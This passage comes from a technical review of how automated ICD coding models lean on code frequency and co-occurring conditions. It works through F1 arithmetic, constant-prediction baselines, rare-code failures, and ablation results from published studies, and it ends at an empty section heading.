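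| Network | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one attention head | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| One layer, two heads | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Two layers, one head | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| Two layers, two heads | 0 | 13 | 23 |

The one-layer networks learned a strong shortcut and kept using it, as expected from the earlier studies. The two-layer networks also learned it at first, but many later replaced it with the real rule.

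Chou and Hoang's explanation uses the same gradients as the A70 example. Once the shortcut gives confident, correct answers on 90% of the lists, those lists produce almost no gradient. The network still gets the exceptions wrong, so they produce large gradients. Based on example counts alone, the exceptions' gradients should be r/(1 − r) times as large as the rest, or nine times at r = 0.9. The measured ratio at the end of training averaged about 9 in the one-layer network with one head and 17 in the two-layer network with two heads. A second layer may let the network build the real rule while the shortcut is still in place. The measurements fit this explanation, but Chou and Hoang did not intervene on the gradients to test it.

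Even within the experiment, greater depth was not a reliable advantage. With stronger weight decay, which keeps weights small, 21 of 30 two-layer, two-head runs reached a perfect score at r = 0.9, but 15 of those 21 later fell back to the shortcut. In a harder version of the task, with three possible answers, the best one-layer network succeeded in half its runs, while no two-layer network succeeded in more than 27% of its runs.

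"Imbalance" in this study means the share of examples that agree with the shortcut. Chou and Hoang did not make one label rarer than another, so their result is not evidence that a skewed code list helps. Their training data also included many exceptions. At r = 0.9, about 1,640 lists contradicted the shortcut, and all were correctly labeled. A code with ten positives might have only one exception, and in hospital data that exception might be a coding error.

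The balanced networks failed for a reason that may not apply to clinical notes. They never learned to add up the list reliably, and the shortcut could not have drawn them away from the real rule because it was useless at r = 0.5. In other networks, a temporary shortcut seems to have helped them start learning this difficult calculation. The evidence for an ICD code is often a single explicit phrase, such as "blood tests confirmed psittacosis", which a network can learn without that help if it sees enough examples.

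## Frequent codes as default answers

A network that has learned only how common each code is can still score well on some codes. Judging whether a trained model uses the notes therefore starts with calculating what it could score without them.

### The score of a model that reads nothing

Suppose a code applies to a share p of N test notes, and a model assigns it to every note. The model makes pN correct predictions and (1 − p)N incorrect ones, and it misses nothing. Its F1 is

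2pN / (2pN + (1 − p)N) = 2p / (1 + p)

Assigning a code to notes at random gives a lower F1 than assigning it to every note. If p is the share of notes that have the code, a model that assigns it to a random share q of the notes has an F1 of about 2pq/(p + q), which rises with q and reaches 2p/(1 + p) when q is 1.

Using a code as a default answer yields a substantial F1 score only when the code is very common. If I10 (high blood pressure) applies to 40% of notes, assigning it to every note gives an F1 of 0.57. Doing the same with A70 (psittacosis), which applies to 10 notes in 40,000, gives 0.0005.

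Some coding datasets have codes that are far more common than I10. One is Cantemist, a set of 1,300 Spanish cancer cases with codes from ICD-O, the ICD's companion list for tumors. The shares below come from *Automatic ICD Code Classification with Label Description Attention Mechanism* (Chapman and Neumann, 2020).

| Code | Meaning | Share of test documents | F1 if assigned to all |
|---|---|---|---|
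| 8000/6 | Tumor, metastatic | 83% | 0.91 |
| 8000/1 | Tumor, uncertain whether benign or malignant | 74% | 0.85 |
| 8000/3 | Tumor, malignant | 42% | 0.59 |
| 8140/3 | Adenocarcinoma | 21% | 0.35 |
| 8010/3 | Carcinoma | 9% | 0.17 |

An F1 of 0.91 would normally suggest an excellent model, but on 8000/6 it is what a model earns without opening a single document.

Micro-F1 can also be calculated for a fixed list of codes assigned to every document. A code's share is the fraction of documents that have it. If the list has K codes whose shares add up to S, and documents have c codes on average, the micro-F1 is 2S/(K + c). Adding another code raises the score if that code's share is more than half the current score. The Cantemist test set averages 5.4 codes per document, and the best list for it has three codes and scores about 0.47.

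### Trained models that gave every document the same codes

Chapman and Neumann built two kinds of classifier for a 2020 competition on these data, and the simpler one made all its predictions from a single BERT summary of the document. One version of it, trained with ordinary binary cross-entropy, assigned the two most common codes to every document. Its F1 of 0.491 and precision of 0.855 on a development set looked competitive until they inspected the output. The three most common codes appear in 89%, 76% and 40% of the training and development documents, so assigning all three to every document would also give an F1 of about 0.49.

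The default codes match those that the cross-entropy calculation predicts for a network that ignores the text. Such a network outputs only each code's prior probability, so at a threshold of 0.5 it assigns every code whose prior is above 0.5. In Cantemist, those codes are 8000/6 and 8000/1.

Chapman and Neumann then gave present codes more weight in the loss, setting the weight w to the ratio of absent to present codes in each document. With about 600 codes and five or six per document, w is on the order of 100. For a code that appears in a fraction π of documents, the best prediction that ignores the text becomes wπ/(wπ + 1 − π), which exceeds 0.5 when π is more than about 1%. The default list should therefore get much longer, and it did. The simpler classifier assigned the same 52 codes, in the same order, to all 300 test documents. On average, about three or four of the 52 were correct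 for each document.

This constant list scored 48% on mean average precision, the competition's official measure, which is higher when correct codes are ranked near the top. The model that Chapman and Neumann submitted scored 39.4%, although it used 178 different codes and varied them from document to document. They preferred it because it found more of the rare codes. Its micro-F1 was 0.268, higher than the constant list's 0.124 but lower than the 0.47 that would result from assigning the same three codes to every document without reading any of them.

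One recommended check is to compare the number of different codes a model uses across the test set with the number it assigns to each document. The submitted model used 178 codes and assigned 15 per document, while the constant model assigned the same 52 codes to every document. Leaving the two most common codes out of the scoring lowered the mean average precision of the classifier with code descriptions from 50.2% to 23.3%, and leaving out the top nine lowered it to 6.2%.

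Cantemist is an extreme case, with at most 750 documents for training and two codes that apply to most of them. Assigning the same list of codes to every note does much worse on MIMIC. The 50 most common codes in MIMIC-III make up about a third of assignments, so giving all 50 to every note would score a micro-F1 of about 0.16. Networks that score above 0.55 on MIMIC-III must be using the text, but they could still rely on frequency for some codes or notes, and an overall score would not show this.

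### How scores rise with code frequency

*Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV* (2023), a replication study led by Joakim Edin, compared leading coding networks under identical conditions. Several had looked worse than they were because of weak settings and poorly sampled test sets. The team retrained the models and tuned each one's decision threshold, using new splits made by stratified sampling, which keeps the proportion of notes with each code similar in the training and test sets.

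The team also corrected the macro-F1 calculation, which doubled the scores. Macro-F1 can be too low if it includes codes that have no notes in the test set and counts each as zero. If half the codes are absent, even a perfect model scores only 0.5. Some of the apparent failure on rare codes in older papers was therefore a measurement error.

Rare codes remained difficult for every model after these corrections. According to the summary in *Code Like Humans*, F1 for individual codes rose with the logarithm of their frequency up to about 100 training examples, then leveled off. Going from 5 examples to 10 therefore helps about as much as going from 50 to 100. Document length had a negligible effect in the error analysis, although long documents are commonly assumed to cause many of the mistakes.

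Tangudomkit, Chairat and Chaichulee (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for automated ICD-10 coding*, reviewed 24 studies and found that macro-F1 was consistently lower than micro-F1 in those that reported both. In the Danish records, Edin and colleagues found that their model never predicted 20.1% of the disease categories, most of which were rare. The model performed notably worse on categories with fewer than 100 training occurrences than on the rest, while those with more than 10,000 generally had a mean F1 above 0.6.

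The Danish results also include clear exceptions, with some rare categories scoring high and some common ones scoring low. Micro-F1 also varied by specialty, from 53% in child and adolescent psychiatry to 91% in clinical neurophysiology, where patients typically arrive with a suspected diagnosis that a standard test confirms or rejects.

### Rare codes replaced by common relatives

A model that relies on code frequency should often predict a common code in place of a similar but rarer one. A low score on the rare code doesn't show which code the model predicted instead. Bao, Lin and colleagues (2021) describe an error of this kind in *Medical code prediction via capsule networks and ICD knowledge*. They trained a network on MIMIC-III discharge summaries, using only the first three digits of each ICD-9 code, and found that most false positives involved similar codes. In their example, the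 network predicted 008 (other intestinal infections), which occurred 579 times in the data, instead of 007 (intestinal diseases caused by protozoa), which occurred 19 times.

This network's design makes such replacements more likely than in PLM-ICD. PLM-ICD gives every code its own sigmoid, but Bao and colleagues used a softmax output, in which all the codes share a total probability of 1. An increase in the probability of code 008 can therefore directly reduce that of 007. Since 008 is about 30 times as common, the text must be more than about 30 times as probable under 007 as under 008 for an ideal network to rank 007 first.

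Ranking 008 first isn't always a mistake. If a note's text is 20 times as probable under 007 as under 008, and the note must have one of the two codes, the chance that it is 008 is still about 60%. The network's error is a shortcut only if the note clearly identified a protozoan infection. Bao and colleagues do not quote the note or count how often the network replaced common codes with rare ones, so the example shows what a frequency shortcut could look like but doesn't establish that the network used one.

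Another of their examples looks more like a result of scarce training data. The network missed a case of amoebiasis, an infection with amoebas, because words that indicate it, such as "ameba", hardly ever appeared in the training notes. With so few examples, the network couldn't have learned which code those words indicate, even if it had no preference for common codes.

The overall results also show that the network used the clinical text. The ten most common three-digit codes make up 26% of assignments, so a fixed list of those ten would include roughly a quarter of the correct codes. The network's ten highest-ranked codes included 82.3% of the correct codes.

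### Injury records with one dominant answer

The problem is easier to see when each question has only one answer. *Application of Machine Learning to Auto-Code Injury Data in the e-CHIRPP System* (Mukhi, McFaull and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple neural network trained on patients' accounts of how they were injured, taken from Canadian emergency department records. The network filled in 18 variables, such as where the injury happened and whether it was intentional. For three of them (vehicle type, substance use and intent), dominant codes covered more than 90% of cases.

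The network's accuracy on these three variables was 98.84%, 98.67% and 98.36%. Mukhi and colleagues warn that a model could score highly on such variables by always predicting the dominant codes and learning nothing about the others. They don't report how often their network did this.

Accuracy alone doesn't show how much a model improves on always giving the most common answer. For a variable with one answer per case, the accuracy of that baseline is m, the share of cases with the most common answer. A model with accuracy a eliminates (a − m)/(1 − m) of the baseline's errors. If 90% of injuries had the same code for intent, a model with 98.36% accuracy would eliminate 84% of these errors, but if 98% had the same code, it would eliminate only 18%.

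The results for vehicle type give some idea of how much a dominant answer can contribute to accuracy. Most records had a "null" code for this variable, meaning the answer was unknown or irrelevant, as it is for someone who fell down the stairs. When the team retrained the network without these records, accuracy dropped from 98.84% to 84.91%. They attribute the drop to the smaller training set, but removing the records also removed the easiest answer, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Accuracy on substance use and intent stayed above 98% without the null codes, but those variables may have had a different dominant answer.

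### Why summary scores and random samples miss it

Common codes dominate micro-F1. Mullenbach and colleagues calculated the score of a system that is perfect on the 500 most common codes, and their result implies that those codes make up about 73% of all assignments in MIMIC-III. The other 8,400 or so codes make up the rest.

The same arithmetic applies when people check a model by hand. If a hospital reviews a random sample of 200 assigned codes, about 145 will come from the 500 most common ones. Most of the other codes won't appear in the sample, so the reviewers could find very few errors even in a model that never predicts those codes.

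Differences between models also look smaller on micro-F1. HyperAI's *Medical Code Prediction On Mimic Iv Icd 9*, an online table of results from the replication study, gives PLM-ICD a micro-F1 of 62.6% and an older recurrent network 55.5%. Their macro-F1 scores are 29.8% and 16.6%. The older network's score is therefore 11% lower than PLM-ICD's on micro-F1 and 44% lower on macro-F1.

A newer system shows the same contrast. HCC Buddy's *An ICD coding model scored 0.709 on a 50-code subset* (2026), an article on a website for medical coders, describes a preprint whose system beat the strongest comparable model by 0.044 on micro-F1 and 0.157 on macro-F1. The system's micro-F1 was 0.709 on 50 selected codes and 0.527 on all 15,761 codes.

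Macro-F1 gives rare codes the same weight as common ones, but the F1 score for each rare code is imprecise. If a code has ten notes in the whole dataset and a random tenth of the data becomes the test set, the test set will contain one note with that code on average, and there is a 35% chance it will contain none. With a single test note, the model's recall on the code is either 0% or 100%. Stratified sampling makes the code more likely to appear in the test set, but it doesn't increase the total number of notes with the code.

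AUC, the ranking measure from the chest X-ray study, can mislead in the other direction, by making a model seem better at recognizing rare diseases than it is. PLM-ICD's AUC, averaged over codes, is 97.2% in the HyperAI table, far higher than its macro-F1. Suppose that 5 of 20,000 test notes carry a code. An AUC of 97.2% means that, on average, 2.8% of the notes without the code, or about 560, rank above a note with it. If the notes with a code usually rank that low, a threshold low enough to catch them also lets in hundreds of false positives, so no threshold gives the code a good F1.

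### Measurements that reveal default answers

The simplest remedy for misleading averages is to group codes into bins by their number of training notes and score each bin separately. Bao and colleagues used four bins, for codes with 1 to 10 occurrences, 11 to 50, 51 to 100 and more than 100. Pooling the notes within a bin also makes the scores much more precise. A single test note is almost useless for measuring performance on one code, but 500 such codes provide 500 notes. If the model finds the code in 20% of them, the standard error is about two percentage points, or somewhat more if several notes come from the same patient.

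Bins show where a model fails but not whether it is giving default answers. Comparing recall with the false-positive rate, which is the share of notes without a code that wrongly receive it, helps detect default answers. If predictions don't depend on the text, the two rates are equal for every code, apart from chance differences, because notes with and without the code are equally likely to receive it. A model that gives 8000/6 to all 300 Cantemist test documents has an F1 of 0.91 and a recall of 100%, but its false-positive rate is also 100% because it assigns the code to all of the 50 or so documents that lack it.

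Even a good model should have somewhat higher false-positive rates on common codes, because less evidence is enough to justify assigning them. A model that never predicts a rare code has a false-positive rate of zero on that code but misses every true case, so false-positive and false-negative rates are informative only together.

Another check divides the number of times a model predicts each code by the number of times coders recorded it. If the model uses frequent codes as default answers, this ratio should be greater than 1 for common codes and less than 1 for rare ones. The ratio is zero for the 20.1% of Danish categories that the model never predicted. However, even an ideal model can predict rare codes less often than coders record them. Suppose ten notes contain ambiguous evidence and the model correctly gives each a 30% probability of A70. Three of the notes carry the code, but at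 a threshold of 0.5 the model assigns it to none of them.

Adding up the probabilities without applying a threshold avoids this problem. In the example, they add up to three, the correct number. In a network with a separate offset for each code, such as CAML, the probabilities for each code on the training notes add up to its recorded count at the minimum of the loss, because the upward and downward pushes on the offset balance there. If the probabilities on new notes add up to much less than the recorded count only for rare codes, the model is underestimating those codes.

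The total number of times a model predicts a code can match the actual count even if the model ignores the notes. For example, a baseline that gives every note the label prior matches the counts perfectly. Comparing totals can still show that a model predicts common codes more often than they occur. A failure to use the text can be detected by comparing recall with the false-positive rate.

All of these measures depend on the recorded codes being complete, which they often aren't. In the Danish data, lowering the threshold for hypertension to 0.1 let the model find 86% of the 23,510 cases that coders had recorded. It also flagged 25,529 others, so it predicted hypertension almost twice as often as coders had recorded it. Most of the apparent false positives that the team reviewed by hand were cases the coders had missed, so the high rate may not mean that the model was using a very common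 condition as a default answer. Searle and colleagues found signs of under-recording in MIMIC-III too, so the same caution applies there.

### What each explanation predicts

*Code Like Humans* attributes the failure on rare codes to training with cross-entropy on imbalanced data, which it says biases decision boundaries toward frequent codes. Low scores on rare codes fit this explanation, but would also occur if the model had too few examples of those codes or if the codes were inherently hard to predict. Missing labels can lower scores on codes of any frequency. These explanations differ in their other predictions.

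| Explanation | Rare codes with unmistakable names | Effect of a lower threshold | Effect of more patients, with code shares unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency shortcut | Low scores despite clear evidence | Finds missed cases with few extra errors | Little change |
| Too few examples | Better than other rare codes | Adds many errors | Scores rise |
| Difficult codes | High scores | Adds many errors | Little change |
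| Missing labels | Low scores if coders often omit the code | Finds missed cases, and many apparent errors prove correct | Little change |

These are tendencies, and several causes can affect the same code. Still, the table shows why plotting F1 against frequency can't distinguish a preference for common codes from a scarcity of examples. The preference depends on a code's share of the notes, and scarcity depends on its number of examples. Within one dataset these are proportional, so both causes predict that F1 rises with frequency.

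Comparing datasets of different sizes can partly separate the effect of a code's number of examples from the effect of its share of the dataset. The curve in the replication study levels off at about 100 examples, which would be 0.19% of the notes in MIMIC-III. The Danish categories with a mean F1 above 0.6 generally had more than 10,000 occurrences, or about 0.17% of 5.8 million records. The shares are similar even though the counts differ a hundredfold, as one would expect if the share mattered most. The comparison is loose, though, because the Danish curve may not level off at an F1 of 0.6, and the Danish model predicted broader categories from less complete labels.

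The Danish experiment with training sets of different sizes is stronger evidence, and it supports scarcity as an explanation. Macro-F1 rose by less than a point between 50,000 and 100,000 patients but by more than ten points between 200,000 and 500,000, possibly because many categories reached the minimum number of examples they needed in that range. Even with 1.8 million patients, macro-F1 stayed below 50%, so scarcity may not be the whole explanation.

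Models score much lower when the codes are more specific. Edin and colleagues trained one model on a million patients to predict broad categories and another to predict full ICD-10 codes, of which there are about ten times as many. Macro-F1 was 43.6% for the categories and 10.1% for the full codes. Each full code has fewer examples than its category, but choosing it also requires finer distinctions, such as the exact site or stage of a disease, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from having fewer examples.

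Some rare categories in the Danish data had high scores, which counts against a strong form of the frequency shortcut, where the model rejects rare codes whatever the text contains. The model may still have a weaker preference for frequent codes and assign a rare one only when the evidence is unmistakable. An ideal model would also need stronger evidence for a rare code, so the remaining question is whether this model needs more than the code's low prior probability justifies.

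Lowering the threshold greatly increased the share of recorded cases that the model found for some codes. With a threshold of 0.1, the share rose from 52.8% to 78.6% for obesity and other weight disorders. For hypertension, it rose from 61.3% to 86.0%. Missing labels explain these results better than a frequency shortcut, although a shortcut would also predict such gains. Both diagnoses are common, with thousands of recorded cases in the test set, so a bias against rare codes is unlikely to have caused the original low probabilities. The model also flagged 6,551 unrecorded weight disorders, and 76% of a sample of 50 had explicit mentions of overweight or a high body mass index.

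To demonstrate a frequency shortcut, a study would need rare codes with reliable labels and notes that state the diagnosis clearly. The model would have to rank those notes above nearly all others for the code, yet give them probabilities well below the share that actually carry it. Even then, the cause might be that the model had too few examples to learn how strong the evidence is. Researchers could test for that by keeping the same notes with the code and adding only notes without it, which makes the code rarer but keeps the number of examples the same. Hackstein and Bender did this with images. The coding studies instead compared codes that differ in wording and difficulty as well as frequency, or added notes with and without the code together.

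## Predicting a code from the conditions that usually accompany it

When a network correctly identifies one diagnosis from the text and predicts a second from the first, its codes still vary between patients, unlike those of a network that ignores the text. It therefore appears to identify both diagnoses from the text. Comparing recall with the false-positive rate for the second code doesn't reveal this shortcut either, because patients with the second condition have the first more often than other patients do.

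### How a companion becomes a cue

Suppose again that 16,000 of 40,000 training notes carry I10 (high blood pressure). Suppose also that 8,000 notes carry E11.9 (type 2 diabetes) and 6,000 of those also carry I10. The probability of I10 given E11.9 is then 6,000/8,000, or 0.75.

If the phrase "type 2 diabetes" appears in all 8,000 notes with E11.9 and no others, it appears in 37.5% of the notes with I10 and 8.3% of those without, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 4.5 for I10. I10 is so common that a ratio of 1.5 is enough to reach a prediction threshold of 0.5, so a model can predict I10 from the mention of diabetes alone.

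The table divides the 8,000 diabetes notes by whether they mention high blood pressure.

| | Mention high blood pressure | Don't mention it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With I10 | 5,700 | 300 | 6,000 |
| Without I10 | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

A network that relies only on diabetes gives I10 a probability of 75% in all 8,000 notes and assigns it every time, for an F1 of 0.86 on these patients. A network that relies on mentions of high blood pressure assigns I10 to 5,800 notes and has an F1 of 0.97. Although both scores are fairly high, the networks disagree on all 2,200 notes that don't mention high blood pressure. I10 is correct for 300 of those notes, so its probability there should be 14%. The two diseases are linked, but the first network wrongly applies the figure for diabetic patients in general to patients whose notes give no sign of high blood pressure.

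The 300 notes that are labeled I10 but don't mention hypertension also strengthen the shortcut, because the network can lower its loss on them only by relying on something else, such as diabetes.

A model can also learn to predict a code from a patient trait such as age. *A Novel Method to Metigate Demographic and Expert Bias in ICD Coding* (2024) gives the example of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that is more common in old age. Because the code and old age often appeared together in the training data, the model tended to assign the code to elderly patients and overlook the note.

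### Why rare codes lose the most

The probability of code B given code A cannot exceed the number of notes with B divided by the number with A. The presence of A can therefore raise the probability of B above 50% only if B is more than half as common as A. As a result, when models predict codes from the conditions that usually accompany them, the codes they wrongly add are mostly common ones. The main error with rare codes is failing to assign them.

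Suppose nine of the ten notes with A70 (psittacosis) also carry J96.00, a code for acute respiratory failure that appears in 4,000 notes overall. The probability of J96.00 given A70 is 90%, but the probability of A70 given J96.00 is only 0.2%. A model that recognizes psittacosis may therefore assign J96.00 to a patient who never had respiratory failure, but a mention of respiratory failure is far too little evidence for A70.

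The companion's absence can do more harm. In the earlier example, 9 of the 13 notes that contain the word "psittacosis" carry A70, which gives odds of 9 to 4. About nine in ten notes without A70 lack respiratory failure, compared with one in ten notes with it. A network that treats this absence as evidence independent of the word "psittacosis" divides the odds by nine, and the probability of A70 falls from 69% to 20%. It would miss A70 in the invented discharge summary, whose patient had pneumonia but no respiratory failure. The evidence is probably not independent, because the four patients whose doctors considered psittacosis and ruled it out may have been just as ill as those who had it.

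The figure of nine in ten is also imprecise, because the network has only ten notes to learn it from. The true share of psittacosis patients with respiratory failure could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to nearly 100%. The 75% figure for diabetes and high blood pressure comes from 8,000 notes and is accurate to about one percentage point.

When a model predicts a rare code from a condition that usually accompanies it, a few errors can sharply lower the score for that code. If the code applies to ten notes and the model finds eight of them with no false positives, the F1 is 0.89. Wrongly adding the code to 20 other notes lowers the F1 to 0.42, whereas 20 more errors on a common code such as I10 would hardly change its score.

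### Drug use inferred from drinking and smoking

The most direct measurements of this shortcut come from a task closely related to coding. Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, gave language models the social history sections of MIMIC-III records, where clinicians write about drinking, smoking and drug use. The models had to find any mention of drugs, then classify the use as current, past, or none/unknown. Human annotators had marked the correct answers.

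The researchers measured the false-positive rate, here the share of notes without documented drug use for which the model reported current or past use. They calculated it separately for patients with and without a documented history of drinking, and did the same for smoking. A model that relied only on the note's information about drugs should have similar rates in both groups.

| Model and method | Drinkers | Other patients | Smokers | Other patients |
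|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, instructions only | 66.2% | 28.8% | 61.1% | 29.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, three examples | 48.3% | 11.7% | 36.4% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, up to eight examples | 45.5% | 10.8% | 30.2% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, warning | 40.7% | 5.4% | 29.6% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, step-by-step reasoning | 33.8% | 6.8% | 25.9% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before fine-tuning | 73.1% | 37.4% | 74.1% | 33.7% |
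| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 32.4% | 12.2% | 36.4% | 7.3% |
| Llama3-Med42-70B, three examples | 66.9% | 16.2% | 57.4% | 19.5% |
| Qwen-72B, three examples | 62.8% | 46.8% | 53.1% | 53.2% |

Nearly every row shows a large gap. Even Med42, a version of Llama with extra medical training, was about four times as likely to report nonexistent drug use for drinkers as for other patients. Qwen-72B is a partial exception. It was wrong about half the time whether or not the patient smoked, so smoking can't explain its errors.

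Drinkers' notes may differ from other notes in many ways, so Sakib and colleagues also removed the mentions of alcohol and reran the models. With instructions only, Llama-3.1-70B's false-positive rate for drinkers fell from 66.2% to 55.2%. They conclude that the mentions cause some of the errors. But the rate for other patients also fell, from 28.8% to 25.2%, so the gap between the groups shrank by only a fifth. Across the five setups they tested, removing mentions of alcohol narrowed the gap by between a fifth and just over half. Removing mentions of smoking narrowed the smoking gap by no more than 17% in the four setups that had one. The mentions therefore seem to explain only part of the difference. Many drinkers also smoke, so removing mentions of one habit may leave mentions of the other, and the remaining text may still suggest a history of substance use.

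The errors also differed by sex. With instructions only, Llama-3.1-70B wrongly reported drug use for 71.2% of male drinkers and 53.7% of female drinkers, but among other patients the rates were almost equal (28.4% for men and 29.1% for women). The fine-tuned model had a similar gap among drinkers (36.5% for men and 22.0% for women), while Qwen-72B made more errors on women (68.3%) than on men (60.6%). The percentages match groups of only 104 male and 41 female drinkers, which would give Llama-3.1-70B's 17-point gap a margin of error of about 18 points.

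Prompting reduced the errors but did not remove the pattern. Adding a warning never to assume that one behavior implies another, and to extract only explicit information, more than halved the false-positive rate for non-drinkers compared with three examples alone. The rate for drinkers was still more than seven times the rate for non-drinkers. Step-by-step reasoning worked better than the warning for drinkers. Its prompt included the three examples, so its result should be compared with the 48.3% rate for the examples alone rather than with 66.2%. On that comparison, the reasoning lowered the rate by about 14 points.

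Written reasoning can also contain unsupported statements. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025), a language model used as a judge found them in 25.4% of Llama-3.3-70B's reasoning for predictions of death and disease, and in 7.7% of GPT-4o's.

Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on annotated notes more than halved its errors and narrowed the drinking gap from 36 points to 20. For all these methods, Sakib and colleagues report only false-positive rates, so some of the improvement may come from models answering "none" more often and missing more real drug use. They also group explicit denials of drug use with notes that don't mention it, although a false positive after a denial is a worse misreading.

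### A stomach word and an intestinal code

There is less evidence that actual coding models use companion cues. In *CoLa-ICD*, Cheng, Liesaputra and Trotman (2026) compare their network with an earlier one, GKI-ICD, on a MIMIC-III note labelled with 45.13, a procedure code for endoscopy of the small intestine. GKI-ICD gave its highest attention for this code to single words such as "antrum", the lower part of the stomach. The researchers attribute this to co-occurrence bias and note that the word has little to do with examining the small intestine.

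Their explanation is plausible. An endoscope inserted through the mouth passes through the stomach on its way to the small intestine, so a report on the procedure will often mention the antrum. But the word "antrum" would also appear in a report on an examination of the stomach alone, for which 45.13 would be the wrong code.

This is a single example from a note the researchers selected. They describe 45.13 as a frequent code, so the example doesn't show how accompanying conditions affect predictions of rare codes. They also didn't remove "antrum" to see whether GKI-ICD's prediction changed. They ran a removal test only on their own network. Deleting the five consecutive tokens with the most attention lowered a code's probability by 0.097 on average, compared with 0.023 for five random tokens.

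### Models that use code correlations on purpose

CoLa-ICD itself contains a component that learns from co-occurrence. Many researchers treat the codes that occur with a rare code as useful information, because the few notes with the rare code provide so little. Tsai, Huang and Chen (2021), in *Modeling Diagnostic Label Correlation for Automatic ICD Coding*, improved on the best existing predictors for MIMIC by modeling how diagnoses occur together. *HieNet* (2022) attributes a 10.7% improvement in macro-F1 on MIMIC-III to its co-occurrence component. If that figure is relative, the gain is about one point at the scores typical of that dataset.

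In *Rare Codes Count*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that label-wise attention learns useful relations among frequent codes but leaves rare codes almost unconnected. Their network links codes by how often they appear together. Because a rare code appears with few others in the data, the network also links groups of codes for similar organs or the same body system. On codes with 2 to 10 training notes, F1 rose from 4.2% for a label-wise attention baseline to 6.7% for the network. Adding copies of the notes with their sentences shuffled raised it to 7.2%.

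The gain rose to 7.4% when the team calculated the links from all of MIMIC-III and from MIMIC-IV. This result is less convincing because the data behind the links then included the correct codes for the test notes. If a code appears in only a few notes, one test note can noticeably change which codes are linked to it.

*Rare Codes Count* also compares the words that two networks gave the most attention in an example of code 484.7, pneumonia in certain fungal infections, which has 17 notes. The baseline focused on "discharge", "date" and "marrow". The new network, which has built-in relations between codes, focused on "pneumonia", "aspergillus" (a mold) and "lobe". The paper considers the baseline's words irrelevant, but "marrow" could be a cue from an accompanying condition, since the patient had several bone marrow biopsies and people with blood cancers are especially prone to fungal pneumonia.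 If so, the new network relied less on that condition than the baseline did in this example.

In ProBias, Chen and colleagues enrich rare codes with information from common ones, but not the reverse. For each pair of a rare and a common code, the system takes the share of the rare code's notes that also carry the common code. It sorts these shares into ranges, and each range has a learned value that raises or lowers the rare code's attention to the common one. The enriched representation of a rare code is the same for every note, so the presence of acidosis in a note doesn't directly lead the model to predict urea cycle disorder. But the representation determines which words the model attends to, and these may include words for the common condition.

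The shares are least reliable for the rarest codes, where they are most needed. If a code has only one training note, its share is 100% for every common code on that note, including any that are there by chance. ProBias still raised the best macro-F1 on the ICD-10 part of MIMIC-IV from 6.3% to 7.7%.

CoLa-ICD weights its links by a measure that compares how often two codes appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

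PPMI(i, j) = max(log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))], 0)

For diabetes and high blood pressure in the invented data, the ratio is 0.15/(0.2 × 0.4), or about 1.9, and PPMI is 0.63. For A70 and J96.00, the ratio is 9 and PPMI is 2.2. PPMI prevents common codes from dominating, as intended, but it also exaggerates coincidences among rare codes. If two codes each appear in only one note, and it happens to be the same note, their ratio is 40,000 and their PPMI is 10.6.

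*CoRelation* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lets the relations between codes depend on the note. The network first estimates each code's probability from the text and keeps the 300 most likely codes. These codes then exchange information with broader disease categories, which gives each code a second probability. The final probability is a weighted average of the two, with a learned weight. This design can also learn that some codes exclude each other. For example, most patients with flu have only one type, so strong evidence for one flu code should usually lower the probability of another.

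To show that the learned relations make medical sense, Luo and colleagues note that the three categories most relevant to urinary retention in one case were all types of anemia or related blood disorders. They cite a study as evidence of a link between urinary retention and anemia, but according to its title, that study is about fluid retention in patients with chronic kidney disease, which is a different condition. The network may have learned an accidental association that its designers mistook for medical knowledge.

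All four studies include experiments in which the researchers removed or simplified the co-occurrence component. The table gives macro-F1 on all codes in MIMIC-III.

| Model | What the comparison adds | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rare Codes Count* | Co-occurrence links | 10.1% | 10.3% |
| CoRelation | Note-dependent code relations | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| ProBias | Co-occurrence shares on existing links | 12.4% | 13.3% |
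| CoLa-ICD | Co-occurrence links | 12.8% | 13.5% |

Co-occurrence information improved results in every comparison, but never by as much as one point. The larger improvements in the headline results come mainly from other parts of the models, such as better code descriptions. Removing the co-occurrence links from CoLa-ICD lowered F1 on codes with 1 to 10 training notes from 19.4% to 17.4%, while removing the added synonyms and other descriptive terms lowered it to 15.3%. Synonyms help a model recognize direct evidence for a rare code, so the model has less need to guess the code from the conditions that usually accompany it.

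### A test in which correlations lowered the scores

In *Intriguing Effect of the Correlation Prior on ICD-9 Code Assignment*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) set out to show that using correlations between codes helps models assign them, but found that it hurts. They trained three language models to predict ICD-9 diagnosis or procedure codes from discharge summaries. In some runs, the models also had to predict related codes, such as those doctors use to bill for procedures. In others, an extra loss term penalized predictions whose correlations differed from those in the training data. The researchers call the assumption behind both methods the "correlation bias".

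On the 50 most common codes of each type, both methods lowered macro-F1 in every experiment. For procedure codes, ClinicalBERT's score fell from 45.3% to 39.7% when it also predicted billing codes for procedures, and to 40.4% with the extra loss term alone. The worst combination lowered the score of another model, Longformer, from 47.1% to 21.2%.

On the full set of codes, neither method made a clear difference. Scores rose for some codes and fell for others, and the changes were larger for rare codes and codes with weak correlations. In most of the code groups examined, fewer than half of the scores improved.

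These results don't refute the studies that report gains on rare codes. The clear losses were on common codes, which have enough examples of their own and least need help from the codes that accompany them. On the full set, macro-F1 was only about 1% with or without correlations, so the models had learned too little for the comparison to be good evidence about rare codes. Yang and colleagues also ran each experiment only once and didn't tune the strength of the extra loss term. Predicting additional codes is harder in itself, which may explain the losses instead of the correlations.

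The experiments show that how a model uses co-occurrence matters. ProBias and CoLa-ICD use it to improve their representations of codes, while the extra loss term pushes a model to reproduce the training correlations in its predictions. If 75% of diabetic patients in training had high blood pressure, that term rewards predicting high blood pressure for a similar share of diabetic patients, whether or not their notes mention it.

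### When a companion should count

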